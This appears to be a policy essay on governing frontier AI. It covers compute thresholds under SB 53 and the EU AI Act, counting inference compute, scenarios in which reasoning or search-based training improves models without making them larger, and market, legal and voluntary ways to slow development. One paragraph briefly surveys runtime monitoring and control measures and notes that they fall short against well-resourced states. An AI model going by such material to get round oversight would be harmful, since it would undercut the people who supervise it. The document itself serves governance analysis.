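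The simplest fix is to count serving compute too, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could report when a customer uses more compute to run a model than was used to train it. That would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn what its customer was doing. A popular model would also exceed this threshold just because it had many users.

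Regulators can instead test what models can do. Ord says that the EU's AI Office can already designate a model based on its capabilities, and that the Act's code of practice tells developers to take serving compute into account. SB 53 has no such flexibility. Ord also raises the possibility of regulating companies rather than models, which would cover their unreleased systems. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run and found that 15 already have working commercial technology. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself. He would keep the training threshold as a first filter, which seems right, since every known frontier run is far above 10^25 FLOP.

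### If models stop growing but keep improving

Slower growth in model size would make AI safer only if it also slowed the development of dangerous abilities or gave people more time to prepare for them. Whether it would do either depends on how developers use the compute that would otherwise have gone to larger models.

Ord first considers what would happen if developers used more compute to let models reason for longer on each task. If a task takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, so a new model would spread more slowly. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Governments and researchers could then study them before they became common. Stolen parameters would also be worth less, because a thief would still have to pay for the chips to run them.

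The same change makes some kinds of misuse easier. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task, such as making a weapon, needs few answers and can pay for a lot of reasoning on each. More models, including freely available ones, would then be capable enough to help.

In the other world that Ord describes, developers use the compute to run models during training. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search procedure called it thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it had a rating of 5,185 with search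 and 3,055 without it. The rating without search was close to that of the best human players.

The final network was no more expensive to run than the first one. If the same process worked for language models, a developer could release a much more capable model that was no larger and still cheap to serve, and outsiders would have little warning. Ord says it may not work, and as of October 2025 he knew of no lab that had used it successfully on a language model. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has some of the same features, because a computer can check the answers.

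Developers have since combined these approaches with larger training runs. Ord's first scenario assumed that pre-trained models would stay at about the level of GPT-5, which is no longer true after OpenAI's record run for GPT-6 Astra. But the general point about safety still holds. More people can use a model that is cheap to serve, so pressure to make models smaller can speed up the spread of one ability even while it delays the next.

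### Market pressure, law and voluntary agreement

Someone who wants a slower pace of development can compare the market with two deliberate ways of getting it:

| | Market pressure | Regulation | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Low, because it changes with prices, chips and rivals' releases | Higher, if the measure is a good one | Depends on the terms and on who joins |
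| Reversibility | Ends as soon as a larger run looks profitable | Ends when a government repeals the rule | Ends when a member leaves |
| Reach | Models for sale in any country, but hardly any internal use | Whatever the law covers, within its jurisdiction | Members only, including their internal models if they agree to it |

OpenAI's pause in record-size training runs shows how unpredictable the market is. The pause ended when OpenAI had the chips for a larger run, and no one at the company had chosen its length to give safety research time to catch up.

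Laws can disappear quickly too, as the American executive order did after less than 15 months. But a company planning a training run can read a law in advance, and a law can require things no customer asks for, such as testing a model before staff start using it.

Voluntary agreements can cover anything a company does, but they constrain it less than other measures would. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will adopt the other proposals in "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does. Anthropic has some freedom to accept lower profits because it is a public benefit corporation and has to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' returns. Its condition still makes commercial sense, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and does little to slow the industry.

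Market pressure also weakens when slowing down would matter most, because the more dangerous models would also be the more valuable ones. If a larger model is only slightly better than a small one, few customers will pay for it and training it is hard to justify. If it can do the work of expensive specialists, or speed up research on the next model, customers will pay a high price or the developer will use it internally.

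Market pressure could still make it easier to limit extra-large training runs by agreement or by law. When such a run would probably lose money anyway, a company gives up little by agreeing not to attempt it or by accepting a law against it. Companies would give up more by keeping such an agreement once large runs became profitable again, and by then they would need a way to check one another's training.
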